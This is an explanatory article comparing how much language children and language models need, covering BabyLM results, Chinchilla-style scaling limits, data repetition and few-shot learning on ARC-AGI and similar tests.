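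Models trained on similar amounts of speech from different families had scores that differed by several points. Feng and colleagues looked for the cause among 175 features of the transcripts. Models tended to do better when neighbouring words predicted each other more strongly, and when the transcript had more speech from both the child and the adults. This is weak evidence that some homes provide better training text than others, because several of the features largely measure the length of the transcript and chance also had a large effect. The larger GPT-2's grammar scores varied more across the five runs on the largest family's transcript (a standard deviation of 3.4 points) than its average scores did across the twenty families (2.9 points).

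A model can also learn from what a single child saw. In a paper published in *Science* in 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video from a camera on one child's head, recorded between the ages of 6 and 25 months for a project called SAYCam. They paired about 600,000 still frames with 37,500 transcribed utterances. The network turned each frame and each utterance into a list of numbers. Training made the lists for a frame and an utterance more alike if the two had occurred together, and less alike if they had not. If adults often say "ball" when a ball is in view, the word and the image gradually come to have similar numbers.

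The researchers then tested the network on 22 kinds of object or scene. Given a word and four frames from the same child's video, it chose the right frame 61.6 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 25 per cent. On pictures of isolated objects against a plain background, which looked quite different from the child's home, its average accuracy fell to about 35 per cent.

The experiment shows that a general-purpose network can begin to link words to things from about 1 per cent of one child's waking hours. It tests only a limited part of language, because matching nouns to pictures requires no grammar. The network's task was easier than a child's in that it received written transcripts, with the words already separated, instead of sound. It was harder in that the network saw still frames instead of continuous movement and couldn't pick up objects or ask for them.

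### What a good grammar score shows

GPT-BERT's score of 86 per cent on BLiMP is not strong evidence that models trained on little text have caught up with people, because the test barely detects what masked models learn from more text. RoBERTa-base had more than 200 times as much text as GPT-BERT and scored less than one point higher. Bazin and colleagues find that much of what models learn for this kind of test comes from the first 10 million words. A model trained on far more text can therefore learn a great deal more and still get the same score.

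The human figure comes from 20 paid adults who each judged 335 pairs and agreed with the expected answer about 90 per cent of the time. Their majority vote was right 96 per cent of the time, which suggests that many individual errors were slips. GPT-BERT makes more than three times as many errors as the majority vote.

Bazin and colleagues cite evidence that children process sentences much as adults do by the age of five. They estimate that a five-year-old has heard about 50 million words, while the Denver average would give about 22 million. A training set of 100 million words therefore contains between two and five times as much language as a child has heard by that age, when they already handle most of the grammar.

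Some kinds of grammar remain difficult for these models. To turn "The dog that is barking can swim" into a question, an English speaker moves "can" to the front, even though "is" comes first in the sentence. Linguists have long debated how children learn this, because everyday speech contains few sentences that rule out the simpler rule of moving the first auxiliary verb. In the studies that Bazin and colleagues review, models trained on up to 50 million words did little better than chance on forming questions, and more text did not help. Other small models, trained on about 10 million words, did little better than chance on sentences such as "Which article did you file without reading?", in which one question word supplies the object of two verbs.

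Wilcox and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion from BLiMP itself. They found that entries did about as well on the parts of the test that concern these disputed kinds of grammar as on the rest. The later tests are probably the better guide, because they target this grammar more directly. But the small models know more than verb endings. *BabyLM's First Constructions* (2025) examined eight models from the 2024 round and found signs that they had learned various constructions, which are sentence patterns with a meaning of their own, such as "the more, the merrier".

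The disagreement matters for an argument made by Noam Chomsky. He holds that children must be born with some knowledge of grammar, because the speech they hear fits too many possible rules. If a model with no built-in grammar learned the right rules from a child's share of text, it would show that such knowledge isn't strictly necessary. Bazin and colleagues argue that no model has yet done so, but that these failures don't show it to be impossible, since a better design might succeed with the same text.

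Models lag further behind in world knowledge and conversation. GPT-BERT, trained on 100 million words, scored 58.4 per cent on EWoK, where guessing gives 50. Charpentier and colleagues also describe a test of whether models notice when a speaker breaks the unspoken rules of conversation, for example by giving an irrelevant answer. Models trained on 100 million words did much worse on it than children did.

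Small models also seem to learn words in a different order from children. Since 2025 the competition has measured this by recording how well a model predicts each word throughout training. The organisers fit a curve to the results, use it to find when the model learned the word, and compare that with the age at which children learn it. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, which introduced the method, found that models depend far more than children on how often a word occurs. Children learn many concrete nouns early even though words such as "the" are much more common.

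Feng and colleagues tested whether models trained on real family speech come closer to the order in which children learn words. They used each model's success at predicting a word to estimate the age at which half of children can say it. The estimates were no better than those based on a count of how often each word appeared.

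## Why might children need less language than models?

Children may need less language because evolution has prepared them to learn it, because they see and touch what people are talking about, or because they choose what to attend to and have others to teach them. Their brains also have far more connections than any language model has parameters. Another part of the explanation may be that developers have had plenty of text, so they have tried to save computing power rather than data. In most measurements, a larger network or a more data-efficient training method cuts the data needed by a factor of between 2 and 18, while a recent model trains on more than 100,000 times as many words as a child hears.

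### What evolution could have supplied

Frank describes two ways evolution might give children a head start. Infants may have "core knowledge" from birth, a basic grasp of objects, events and agents (beings that act on purpose). Or the structure of their brains may let them acquire this knowledge very quickly. Chomsky makes a more specific proposal, that children also inherit some knowledge of grammar. The failures of small models on question formation neither prove it nor rule it out.

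Either kind of head start could greatly reduce the amount of language a child needs. Suppose an adult says "heron" as a grey bird lands on a pond. The word could mean the bird, its colour, its legs or the act of landing. A child who already divides the scene into objects, and expects a new word to name one of them, has few meanings to test. A network trained only on text has to learn even that "heron" names an object from other sentences.

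Some evidence suggests that built-in structure can substitute for data. A 2025 MIT article describes a competition held by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency to build machines with an infant's common sense. MIT's team combined a neural network with a built-in method for inferring an agent's goals from its actions, and its program succeeded on 98 per cent of the tasks. This shows that such structure works on tests designed for infants, but not that infants have the same structure or that it would reduce the number of words they need.

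Patel's objection, described earlier, is that the genome is too small to hold a trained network. The mismatch is even larger than in his figures. The genome has 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, so it holds at most 2 bits, for a total of 750 megabytes. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Recording each one only as "strong" or "weak" would take 12.5 terabytes, about 17,000 times what the genome can hold.

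But the genome can specify many connections with one short instruction. A rule such as "strengthen links between cells that fire together" can apply to billions of cells. Language models are similar, because the program that defines and trains a network is tiny compared with the weights it produces. Patel accepts this and mentions researcher Adam Marblestone's argument that evolution's more important discovery was the loss functions. In a person, these might correspond to inborn drives such as curiosity or an interest in faces. An infant who finds voices and faces rewarding will spend more time on the parts of its surroundings that help it learn language.

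Evolution's contribution need not include any grammar. Jacob Andreas, a computer scientist at MIT, thinks this contribution has very little to do with language and reflects the general problems of reasoning and learning that living things have always faced. This version of the explanation avoids the genome objection, but it is hard to test on people because every child has an evolutionary history, so there is no comparison group without one.

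### Whether the senses make up the difference

A child who hears "cup" while holding one can connect the word with a shape, a weight and the juice that spills out. Researchers call this connection grounding, and Frank suggests it as another possible reason children learn from fewer words. A model that trains only on text has to infer what cups are like from the words that appear around "cup".

Patel objects that people who are blind or deaf have the same general intelligence as everyone else. Byrnes says much the same of people blind from birth and people who are both deaf and blind, except on tasks that depend directly on the missing sense. Neither cites a study.

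Children born blind still learn to talk, which counts heavily against the idea that children manage with few words because they receive so much other data. Byrnes estimates, without having checked the figure, that more than 99 per cent of the sensory data reaching the brain is visual. If a sighted child's eyes send about 300 terabytes by the age of 12, as guinea pig measurements suggest, the other senses supply less than about 3 terabytes. A child born blind would therefore have received less sensory data by that age than the roughly 20 terabytes in the largest published text corpus.

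The argument is much weaker against the idea that a learner needs some experience of what words refer to. A blind child can hold a cup, hear it break and ask someone to fill it. If a modest amount of experience through any sense is enough, losing one sense would do little harm, but a learner with no senses would be at a serious disadvantage. Deafblind people come closest to this, but they still touch, smell and move, and some could see and hear at first. Helen Keller, the best-known example, lost both senses at 19 months.

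Patel also argues that deaf people who communicate only by signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words and are no less intelligent. He gives no count, and it isn't obvious that they take in so much less language. Sign languages are full languages, so a deaf child whose parents sign may encounter about as much language as a hearing child.

Experiments with models haven't yet shown that grounding saves words, and adding images did not help the BabyLM entries.

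### Learners who choose, and teachers who help

The Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics announced in *Brains over Bots* (June 2025) that a person who learned language at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years. GPT-3's 500 billion tokens would last about that long at 4 million words a year, close to the Denver average, and Llama 3.1's training text would last more than 2.5 million years.

Caroline Rowland and colleagues theorize that the difference between children and models lies more in how children learn than in how much information they receive. Children crawl towards objects that interest them, point at them and put them in their mouths, and adults respond by naming the objects. As children gain skills, they create new opportunities to learn. A model in pretraining receives whatever text comes next and can't ask what a word means.

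In principle, choosing examples can greatly reduce the data a learner needs. For example, a learner might have to find a secret number between 1 and 1,000, where that number and every higher one is "big" and every lower one is "small". If the learner sees random numbers with their labels, it takes about 1,500 examples on average to see both numbers next to the boundary and be certain where it is. A learner who chooses the numbers can start at 500, halve the range each time and finish in 10. A helpful teacher needs only two examples, such as "412 is small" and "413 is big", or just the second if the learner realises that the teacher deliberately picked the first big number.

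The last of these savings depends on understanding what the teacher intends. According to Laura Schulz, a developmental psychologist at MIT, children interpret gestures, ask questions and adapt what they say to what their listener knows. From the start, they also choose what to look at and when to look away. Her colleague Rebecca Saxe described an experiment in which 144 babies watched the same animated animal appear repeatedly on a screen, with a new one mixed in from time to time. The babies looked longer at the new animals, in a pattern that matched a mathematical model of rational exploration.

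That experiment measured attention, not how much data attention saves. Children also have less choice when learning language than in the number game, because they can't search for the one sentence that would resolve a question of grammar and probably wouldn't recognise it if they heard it. They overhear a lot of speech that isn't adapted to them. When BabyLM entrants gave small models a teacher, the gains were slight, but those models could not point at anything or decide what to explore.

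Frank sees some support for the social explanation in chat assistants, which improved greatly once developers trained them on people's ratings of their answers. But those assistants had already been trained on hundreds of billions of words, so their improvement shows that feedback can make a trained model more useful, not that it reduces the text needed to learn a language.

### How far a bigger network could go

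Larger networks generally need less data to reach a given loss, and the brain is larger than any current model if each of its 100 trillion synapses counts as one parameter. Patel estimates that a leading model has 5 trillion parameters, which would make the brain about 20 times as large. Some people therefore expect that much larger models would learn as efficiently as humans do.

Patel's reply rests on a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and its training data. The formula comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the paper by Hoffmann and colleagues that introduced Chinchilla:

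L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can foresee exactly what a writer will say next. A/N^a is the loss added by the network's limited size, and B/D^b is the loss added by limited data. The constants come from fitting the formula to more than 400 training runs, which gave a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

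The computation needed for training is roughly 6 × N × D. On a fixed budget, a developer who makes the network 1 per cent larger must therefore use about 1 per cent less data. The change reduces the size penalty by a per cent of itself and increases the data penalty by b per cent of itself. At the best division of the budget these two effects cancel:

a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

The size penalty is then b/a times the data penalty, so the two together come to (1 + b/a) × B/D^b. Now suppose that the network could be as large as anyone liked. The size penalty would vanish, and the data penalty could grow to fill the space it left without raising the loss. The unlimited network would need only D′ tokens, where

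B/D′^b = (1 + b/a) × B/D^b

and therefore

D/D′ = (1 + b/a)^(1/b)

With Hoffmann's constants, an infinitely large network would reduce the data needed by a factor of 1.82 to the power 3.57, or about 8.5, which Patel rounds to 10. It would still need more than a tenth of the data.

Hoffmann's constants were slightly wrong, but correcting them makes little difference. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered the results of 245 training runs from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart. They found that the original paper's fitting program had stopped too early and that the published constants were rounded too coarsely. Their fit gives a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658, which lowers the limit on the saving from 8.5 times to 7.1. For a brain-sized network, with 20 times the parameters, the corrected formula predicts a saving of about 4 times.

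These limits apply only to models whose developers divide computation optimally between model size and data, which means using about 20 tokens per parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested this recommendation and found that it held up. But developers often depart from it on purpose, because a small model is cheaper to run. They may use 2,000 tokens per parameter, according to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025). For a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 16 trillion tokens, the corrected formula implies that a network of unlimited size could match it with about 175 times less data, because so much of the text was making up for the model's small size. Patel's factor of 10 is therefore too low for such models. But the reduced amount of data would still be almost 700 times what a child hears.

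All of these calculations extrapolate far beyond the experiments the formula is based on, which used networks of up to about 16 billion parameters and at least 5 billion tokens. A child who hears 100 million words, or about 133 million tokens, has roughly one token for every 750,000 synapses. The most extreme runs that Besiroglu and colleagues recovered had a little under one token for every two parameters, and the formula already failed there. Losses in some of these runs were up to 70 per cent higher than in others that used similar amounts of computation.

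Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, confirmed that the formula goes wrong where size and data are badly out of balance. The reason is that it adds the two penalties as if they were independent, whereas extra parameters help more when there is also more data. Their version raises the sum of the penalties to a power, k:

L = E + (A/N^a + B/D^b)^k

On their own training runs, this reduced the average error for the most distant predictions from 5.2 per cent to 0.7 per cent. It doesn't make the argument from size any stronger, because the best balance between parameters and data follows from the same condition as before, so the limit is still (1 + b/a)^(1/b). With the exponents they found on two full sets of training runs, the limit is 2.7 for one set and 7.7 for the other.

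Hoffmann's formula also assumes that a model trains on each piece of text once. A large network might gain much more from a small corpus by training on it repeatedly. Kim and colleagues tested this by training networks of 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters with many passes through the same 200 million tokens of web text, or about 150 million words. With ordinary settings, the largest network did worse than one less than half its size. It had overfitted, meaning it had learned peculiarities of its training text that did not carry over to new text.

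The remedy was weight decay, which reduces memorisation by pulling a network's weights towards zero. With weight decay at up to 30 times the usual strength, the loss fell smoothly as the networks grew. The curve fitted to the results levels off at a loss of 3.43, and the network with 1.4 billion parameters came within about 0.04 of that. If the curve holds, a network with as many parameters as the brain has synapses, about 70,000 times more than that network, would gain almost nothing more from the same text.

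A curve fitted to four network sizes is weak evidence about a network 70,000 times larger, and it covers only networks trained with current methods. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (Gwern, 2024) proposes training enormous networks on small, varied and carefully filtered collections of text, with much larger changes to the weights at each step. Such a network might perform badly for most of its training, memorise little, and then learn rules that generalise as people's do. If so, the brain's size could matter a great deal after all. Gwern has not tested the idea at this scale and rates it "unlikely" to be correct.

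### Developers have been saving computation

Training sets are large partly because web text has been plentiful, while chips and electricity are expensive. Developers have therefore looked for the best result from a given amount of computation. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* compares two DeepMind models that took about the same computation to train. Gopher had 280 billion parameters, and Chinchilla had a quarter as many but was trained on four times as much text. Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent on a broad set of exam questions, against 60.0 for Gopher. DeepMind got this better result by training a smaller model on more text, which is the opposite of what a developer would do to save data.

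Training a model on the same text again is also unattractive, because a second pass over old text takes as much computation as a first pass over new text, and the model learns a little less from it. But new text may become scarce. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that the computation used for pretraining grows fourfold each year, while the supply of web text grows by only 3 per cent. Researchers have therefore begun to ask how much more a model could learn from the same text if computation were unlimited.

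For the first few passes, rereading works almost as well as reading something new. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained one network on 178 billion tokens of fresh text and another of the same size on 44 billion tokens, four times over. The second finished with a loss only 0.5 per cent higher. After hundreds of such runs, they fitted a formula for the amount of fresh text that would be worth as much as U tokens read once and then repeated R times:

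D′ = U + 15U × (1 − e^(−R/15))

Four passes over a text (R = 3) are worth as much as 3.7 times that amount of fresh text, and ten passes are worth 7.8 times. The total never exceeds 16 times, however many passes the model makes. Repetition could therefore make a child's 100 million words worth at most 1.6 billion fresh words, about a seven-thousandth of the number Llama 3.1 was trained on.

In one experiment, Muennighoff and colleagues trained networks on 100 million tokens, or about 75 million words, which is close to a childhood's worth of language. For a single pass over that text, the network that makes the best use of computation has only about 7 million parameters. The best results came from networks 20 to 60 times larger that made 20 to 60 passes. This cut the loss by more than half but took about 7,000 times as much computation. Few developers would use that much when they could download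 more text.

The limit of 16 applies to networks trained to predict each token from those before it. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) used the same formula to compare such networks with diffusion models, which learn by restoring text with many missing tokens. The diffusion models did better when data was scarce. Repetition stayed useful for longer in their training, perhaps because each pass hides different tokens.

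Kim and colleagues trained several networks on the same 200 million tokens and averaged their predictions. The networks started from different random weights and read the text in different orders, so they learned somewhat different patterns. Five networks of 1.4 billion parameters each, trained with strong weight decay, matched what the standard method would have achieved with 3.75 times as much text. The researchers estimate that this figure would rise to 5.17 with an unlimited number of networks of unlimited size. When eight smaller networks generated text to train a single new one, the new network kept 83 per cent of the group's advantage, so most of the benefit remains without the group.

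Kim and colleagues made their largest saving in data by giving extra mathematical training to a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. Eight copies that reread 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6 per cent on mathematics tests, while a single copy that had read 73 billion tokens scored 39.2. They call this a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency. The comparison overstates the method's advantage, because the copy with more data used the settings from an earlier paper. Reducing the batch size (the amount of text a network processes between changes to its weights) had by itself raised the score on 4 billion tokens from 30.6 to 34.5. The Llama model had also finished its original pretraining, so the result applies to adding a skill rather than learning a language from nothing.

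Another approach generates new text from the old. In *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining* (2025), Yang and colleagues paired documents on related subjects in a corpus, trained a model to write the second document of each pair from the first, and used it to produce new documents for pretraining. Models with 3 and 6 billion parameters learned more from a mix of the original and generated text than from repeating the original. They gained up to about 60 per cent of the improvement that 20 times as much real text would have brought. If scores rise by a constant amount with each doubling of the data, that is equivalent to having about six times as much real text.

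Some useful training data contains no language. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) describes networks trained first on grid patterns in which each square changes according to the squares around it. Each sequence followed a different random rule, so the network had to work out the rule to predict the next step. After about 160 million tokens of these patterns, networks learned ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times faster. The patterns helped more than preliminary training on 1.6 billion tokens of web text. The result gives some support to Andreas's idea that the way evolution prepares humans for language may have little to do with language itself, though the measured benefit is less than a factor of two.

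Recent gains have been small at the scale of a young child's experience. On 8 September 2026, the leading entry in BabyLM's 10-million-word track scored 42.25 overall, compared with 41.80 for the best entry from any other team. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, credit an automated research system with developing the leading entry. The system's methods included adding compact restatements of the training text, so that the model was trained on the same content in different words.

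### The savings beside the gap

| Method | Conditions | Saving in text |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited parameters (Besiroglu and colleagues) | Calculated from corrected constants, one pass | 7.1 times |
| Four passes (Muennighoff and colleagues) | Measured on 44 billion tokens | About 4 times |
| Unlimited passes (Muennighoff and colleagues) | Calculated from the fitted formula | At most 16 times |
| Five networks averaged (Kim and colleagues) | Measured on 200 million tokens | 3.75 times |
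| Eight networks averaged (Kim and colleagues) | Measured on extra mathematical training | 17.5 times |
| Grid patterns before text | Measured on web text, mathematics and code | 1.4 to 1.6 times |

Multiplying these figures would count some savings twice, since Kim and colleagues already combined larger networks with repeated passes. The largest saving alone would reduce the 110,000-fold difference between Llama 3.1 and a child to about 6,300-fold. Inherited structure, grounding and social learning could help explain the remaining difference, but it is not evidence for any one of them. An undiscovered training method could also account for it.

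Part of the remaining gap may not need explaining, because the ratio of 110,000 compares only how much text the two learners received, and they learned different things from it. Llama 3.1 can discuss contract law and write programs in several computer languages, which 13-year-olds do not learn from overhearing adults. On everyday grammar, where small models come near adult scores, the gap is only about two to five times, and several of the methods in the table reduce the data needed by about that factor.

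Models trained on about as many words as a child hears have not reached a child's level in conversation or knowledge of the world, so it is unknown how much more language they need than children do. To find out, researchers would have to keep adding text until a model matched a child on the same test of conversation, and then count the words.

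## After training, how many examples does a model need to learn something new?

A trained language model can often learn a simple rule from a few examples in its context, and the best models now solve more than 90% of the best-known puzzles that test this. Making new knowledge last is harder because developers have to change the weights, which often takes hundreds or thousands of examples and can damage what the model learned earlier. People can also learn from a single example, but they forget much of what they learn that way.

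### What a child keeps from one example

*Remembering New Words* (Wojcik, 2013) describes the study that made children's fast word learning famous. The psychologists Carey and Bartlett told three-year-olds, "Bring me the chromium one. Not the red one, the chromium one." A week or more later, 8 of the 19 children could pick out the chromium object from a set of nine. If only one object was correct, guessing would have produced about two successes. Ten weeks later the children heard the word twice more, and 10 of the 19 succeeded on the next test.

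Given two colours, children who know "red" can work out by elimination that "chromium" means the other one. Toddlers make these guesses quickly and accurately, but *Prior Exposure and Toddlers' Sleep-Related Memory for Novel Words* treats them as only the first stage of learning a word. It estimates that children under two hear 17,000 words a day and learn about ten new ones every two weeks. That is roughly 24,000 words heard for each word learned, although they also learn sounds and grammar from the same speech.

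Children soon forget much of what they learn from one lesson. In a study by Vlach and Sandhofer that Wojcik reviews, about 70 per cent of three-year-olds understood a new word immediately after hearing it, just over 30 per cent a week later, and just over 10 per cent after a month. When the experimenter shook the object, repeated its name and had the children say it, just over 60 per cent still knew the word after a month. The children needed more than one exposure to remember the word, but the extra repetitions took only moments.

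### Recognising a character after one look

Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2015), in *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction*, compared people with machines on a task that allowed only one example. They collected Omniglot, a set of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 writing systems. Forty people each saw one image of an unfamiliar character and had to find that character among 20 from the same alphabet. They were wrong 4.5 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent for guessing.

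The researchers gave the same task to their own program, Bayesian Program Learning (BPL), which treats a character as a set of instructions for drawing it. BPL looks for sequences of pen strokes that could have produced the example, then checks how well those strokes explain each of the 20 candidates. Its error rate was 3.3 per cent, compared with 13.5 per cent for a standard image-recognition network and 8.0 per cent for a network designed for the task.

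All the programs had first trained on 964 other characters from 30 alphabets. Most people know only one or a few alphabets, so the researchers repeated the test after training the programs on only five. In *The Omniglot challenge* (2019), they added a newer network trained on many small one-example tests.

| Program | Errors after 30 alphabets | Errors after 5 alphabets |
|---|---|---|
| BPL | 3.3% | 4.0 to 4.3% |
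| Standard network (2015) | 13.5% | 22.3 to 24.0% |
| Newer network (2019) | 13.7% | 29.3 to 30.8% |

BPL's advantage came partly from its built-in assumptions about drawing and partly from better data, since it trained on recordings of pen strokes as well as on images. The networks needed much more background experience to learn well from one example. When the researchers added rotated copies of the training characters, which quadrupled the number of characters, the newer network's errors fell to 6.0 per cent. Another network, trained on distorted images as well, had an error rate of 1.5 per cent. That is lower than the human error rate, but the people had answered quickly and had no incentive to be accurate.

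### How a model learns from its context

A language model can learn a new notation in a similar way. Suppose its context contains three solved cases with an invented symbol, followed by a fourth to complete:

- 2 § 3 = 7
- 3 § 2 = 7
- 4 § 5 = 21
- 6 § 2 = ?

At least three simple rules fit the first line: double the first number and add the second; add the two numbers, then add 2; or multiply the two numbers and add 1. The second line rules out doubling, which would give 8. The third rules out adding 2, which would give 11. Multiplying and adding 1 fits every line, so the answer is 13.

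The network turns each token into a list of numbers, which successive layers revise. A mechanism called attention lets each position draw on earlier positions, so the numbers at the last equals sign come to reflect the three solved cases. If the network had only the first case, it might divide the probability for the next token between 14, 10 and 13, the answers that the three rules give. A capable model that sees all three cases should put most of the probability on 13. The weights stay the same throughout. Many recent models can also write out possible rules and test them before answering, and this working becomes part of the context.

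Researchers disagree about what the layers compute. One hypothesis, which the LessWrong essay on sample efficiency describes as contested, is that attention changes a network's internal numbers much as a few steps of training would.

Three cases can't prove which rule is correct, because "multiply and add 1, unless the first number is 6" fits them as well as "multiply and add 1" does. A model that answers 13 has a bias from pretraining towards simpler rules. Like Ana in the card game, it needs few examples because it starts with few likely rules.

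The GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, brought this ability to wide attention in 2020. It tested GPT-3 on tasks such as translation and arithmetic with no examples, one example, or several (typically 10 to 100), and found that larger models gained more from the examples. In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni studied a harder ability, combining newly learned words. Someone who learns an invented word for a red circle and another for "three times" should understand the two together without seeing an example of the combination. Their network, trained on many small invented languages, combined such words about as well as people did.

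Learning a whole body of new knowledge from context is harder than spotting a pattern. *CL-bench* (2026) gives models 500 documents or collections of material containing unfamiliar knowledge, such as the rules of an invented system or an unknown procedure, and 1,899 tasks that depend on them. GPT-5.1, the best model tested, solved 23.7 per cent. GPT-5.1 also graded the answers, though *From Context to Skills* (2026) reports that human graders agreed with it more than 90 per cent of the time. The models tested were those of early 2026, and newer ones may do better.

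### Does practice explain the scores on ARC-AGI-2?

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles designed to test learning from a few examples. Each puzzle shows several pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In an easy puzzle, the rule might be that the largest shape takes the colour of the smallest. OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0 per cent in May 2025. By December, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 54.2 per cent, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5 per cent in July 2026.

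The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, tried the puzzles on more than 400 people without special training to check that every puzzle was solvable. A typical person could still score below 100 per cent, because different people may have solved different puzzles. People took about five minutes per puzzle on average.

In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation believes that training on similar puzzles has inflated the scores of leading models. A developer can have a model invent and solve puzzles, check the solutions automatically, and train the model on the reasoning that succeeded. After millions of rounds, a hidden test puzzle may closely resemble one the model has practised. As evidence, the foundation cites reasoning by Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The test represents colours as numbers, and the model correctly called 3 green and 6 magenta, although its instructions gave no colour names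 and did not mention ARC.

That shows the model's training data included ARC material, but not how much this raised its score. The first ARC puzzles came out in 2019, so a model could have learned the colour code from ordinary web text.

Systems built for the ARC competition give a better idea of what practice can do. NVIDIA's team, NVARC, won the 2025 contest with 24 per cent, as Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC Prize 2025*. Its model had no more than 4 billion parameters. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) says that the team trained it on 3.26 million puzzle samples, including altered copies, and that a later version reached 29.72 per cent. A network with only 7 million parameters, trained from scratch on ARC data, scored 7.8 per cent on the public puzzles. Both beat o3's 3.0 per cent, so practice on similar puzzles can make up for a lack of general knowledge.

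These results don't explain the whole rise to 92.5 per cent. Leading models also got better at proposing a rule, checking it against the examples and revising it. They have since done well on tests that look quite different. In the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96 per cent of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Practice probably accounts for a substantial part of the ARC-AGI-2 gain, but outsiders can't calculate the share because the companies don't publish their training data.

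### What remains when the context is gone

A model that has learned the § notation loses it when the three cases leave its context, which can happen in the middle of a task. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* describes a testing program that discarded the oldest messages, including the model's record of what it had already tried, once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol's score roughly tripled when OpenAI kept the model's earlier reasoning and compressed old material instead of deleting it.

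A developer can make the knowledge permanent by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on a small, specialised set of examples. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues say in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) that good results often take hundreds to thousands of examples. Even then, a model may learn a fact in only one direction. After training on "B's mother is A", it may be unable to say who A's son is.

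Lampinen and colleagues compared the two ways of learning by giving Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same invented facts either in its context or through fine-tuning. One set had 3,600 sentences about fictional celebrities. Some sentences gave a person's name before a description, such as "the director of" a certain film. In the test, the model was given the description and had to choose the right name from four options. It was almost always right when it had the sentences in its context, and almost always wrong after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model did worse than guessing because it tended to choose other celebrities' names, which had come after descriptions in its training sentences.

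Context had a smaller advantage in other tests. The researchers built a hierarchy of 110 categories of animals and objects, replaced the real words with invented ones, and described the hierarchy in 2,200 short documents. Fine-tuned models could reverse some of these facts, perhaps because related facts in the documents pointed to the same answer. Context still gave better results overall, but it helped very little when the only fact given about a category was the larger group it belonged to.

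The model with the facts in its context could consult them while answering, as in an open-book exam, but the fine-tuned model had to recall them. A person who had studied the same 3,600 sentences a week earlier would also forget many of them. The experiment therefore shows which method makes facts easier for a model to use, but it doesn't show that fine-tuned models learn worse than people.

*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) taught models artificial languages defined by exact grammatical rules. Fine-tuned models were better at recognising new strings from the language than models given at most 32 examples in context. In-context learning may work better for facts that a model has to combine or reverse, and fine-tuning for regular patterns repeated across many examples.

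Lampinen and colleagues also combined in-context learning with fine-tuning. They put the training documents in a model's context, had it write out rephrasings, reversals and other conclusions, and added these to the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on the larger set often matched or beat learning in context. The method needs no outside facts, but it takes more computation.

### Learning one thing without losing another

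Fine-tuning can also erase older knowledge, because the same weights contribute to many abilities. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add one to other numbers and then to add two. The network lost the ability to add one as it learned to add two.

Continual learning aims to keep adding knowledge without this damage. One remedy, replay, mixes old training material with the new, and *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) examines a version in which the model generates the old material itself. Another remedy keeps most weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. *RL's Razor* (2026) found that models forget less when they learn a new task by reinforcement learning on their own attempts than when they learn it from example answers.

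*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) tries to move what a model learns in context into its weights. One copy of the model, the teacher, can see a worked example. Training brings the answers of a second copy, which can't see the example, closer to the teacher's. If this works across many tasks in succession, a model could learn quickly from its context and then retain what it learned.

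The best systems in the ARC competition already change their weights using only a few examples. NVARC's system, for instance, trains a small set of extra weights separately for each puzzle. In this technique, called test-time training, the program hides one of the example pairs and has the model predict it from the others. It then repeats this with altered copies of the grids, so a few pairs provide a lot of practice. Weights can therefore adapt to very little data, but each extra set only has to work for one puzzle. An assistant that learned from every conversation would have to keep thousands of such changes without letting them interfere with one another.

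### What one new skill costs

Patel argues in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that models learn inefficiently even after pretraining. He says that teaching a model each skill takes at least hundreds of human experts, who write sample answers, explain their reasoning and draw up marking schemes, whereas an educated person doesn't need 100 teachers to learn another programming language. The model also makes hundreds to thousands of attempts at each practice task, while a student might do a textbook problem once or twice.

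Models need many attempts partly because of how reinforcement learning works. In GRPO, a common method, the model produces a group of answers to one problem, a program marks them, and training makes the better answers more likely. If only one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, the model rarely has a success to learn from, and each right-or-wrong mark carries only about 0.01 bits of information on average. A student who fails can read the worked solution or ask a teacher what went wrong. Patel's comparison therefore partly reflects the poorer feedback that models receive, which is also why developers pay experts for sample answers.

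His claim about experts has weaker support. It rests on job advertisements from Mercor and Surge, two companies that supply training data, and on the industry's revenue of billions of dollars a year. These show that developers hire many experts, but a model may not need so many. A company might hire 300 lawyers to finish sooner, or to cover more kinds of contract than any one lawyer handles. Kim and colleagues' experiment with extra mathematical training, described earlier, also suggests that developers could train with less data if they used more computation.

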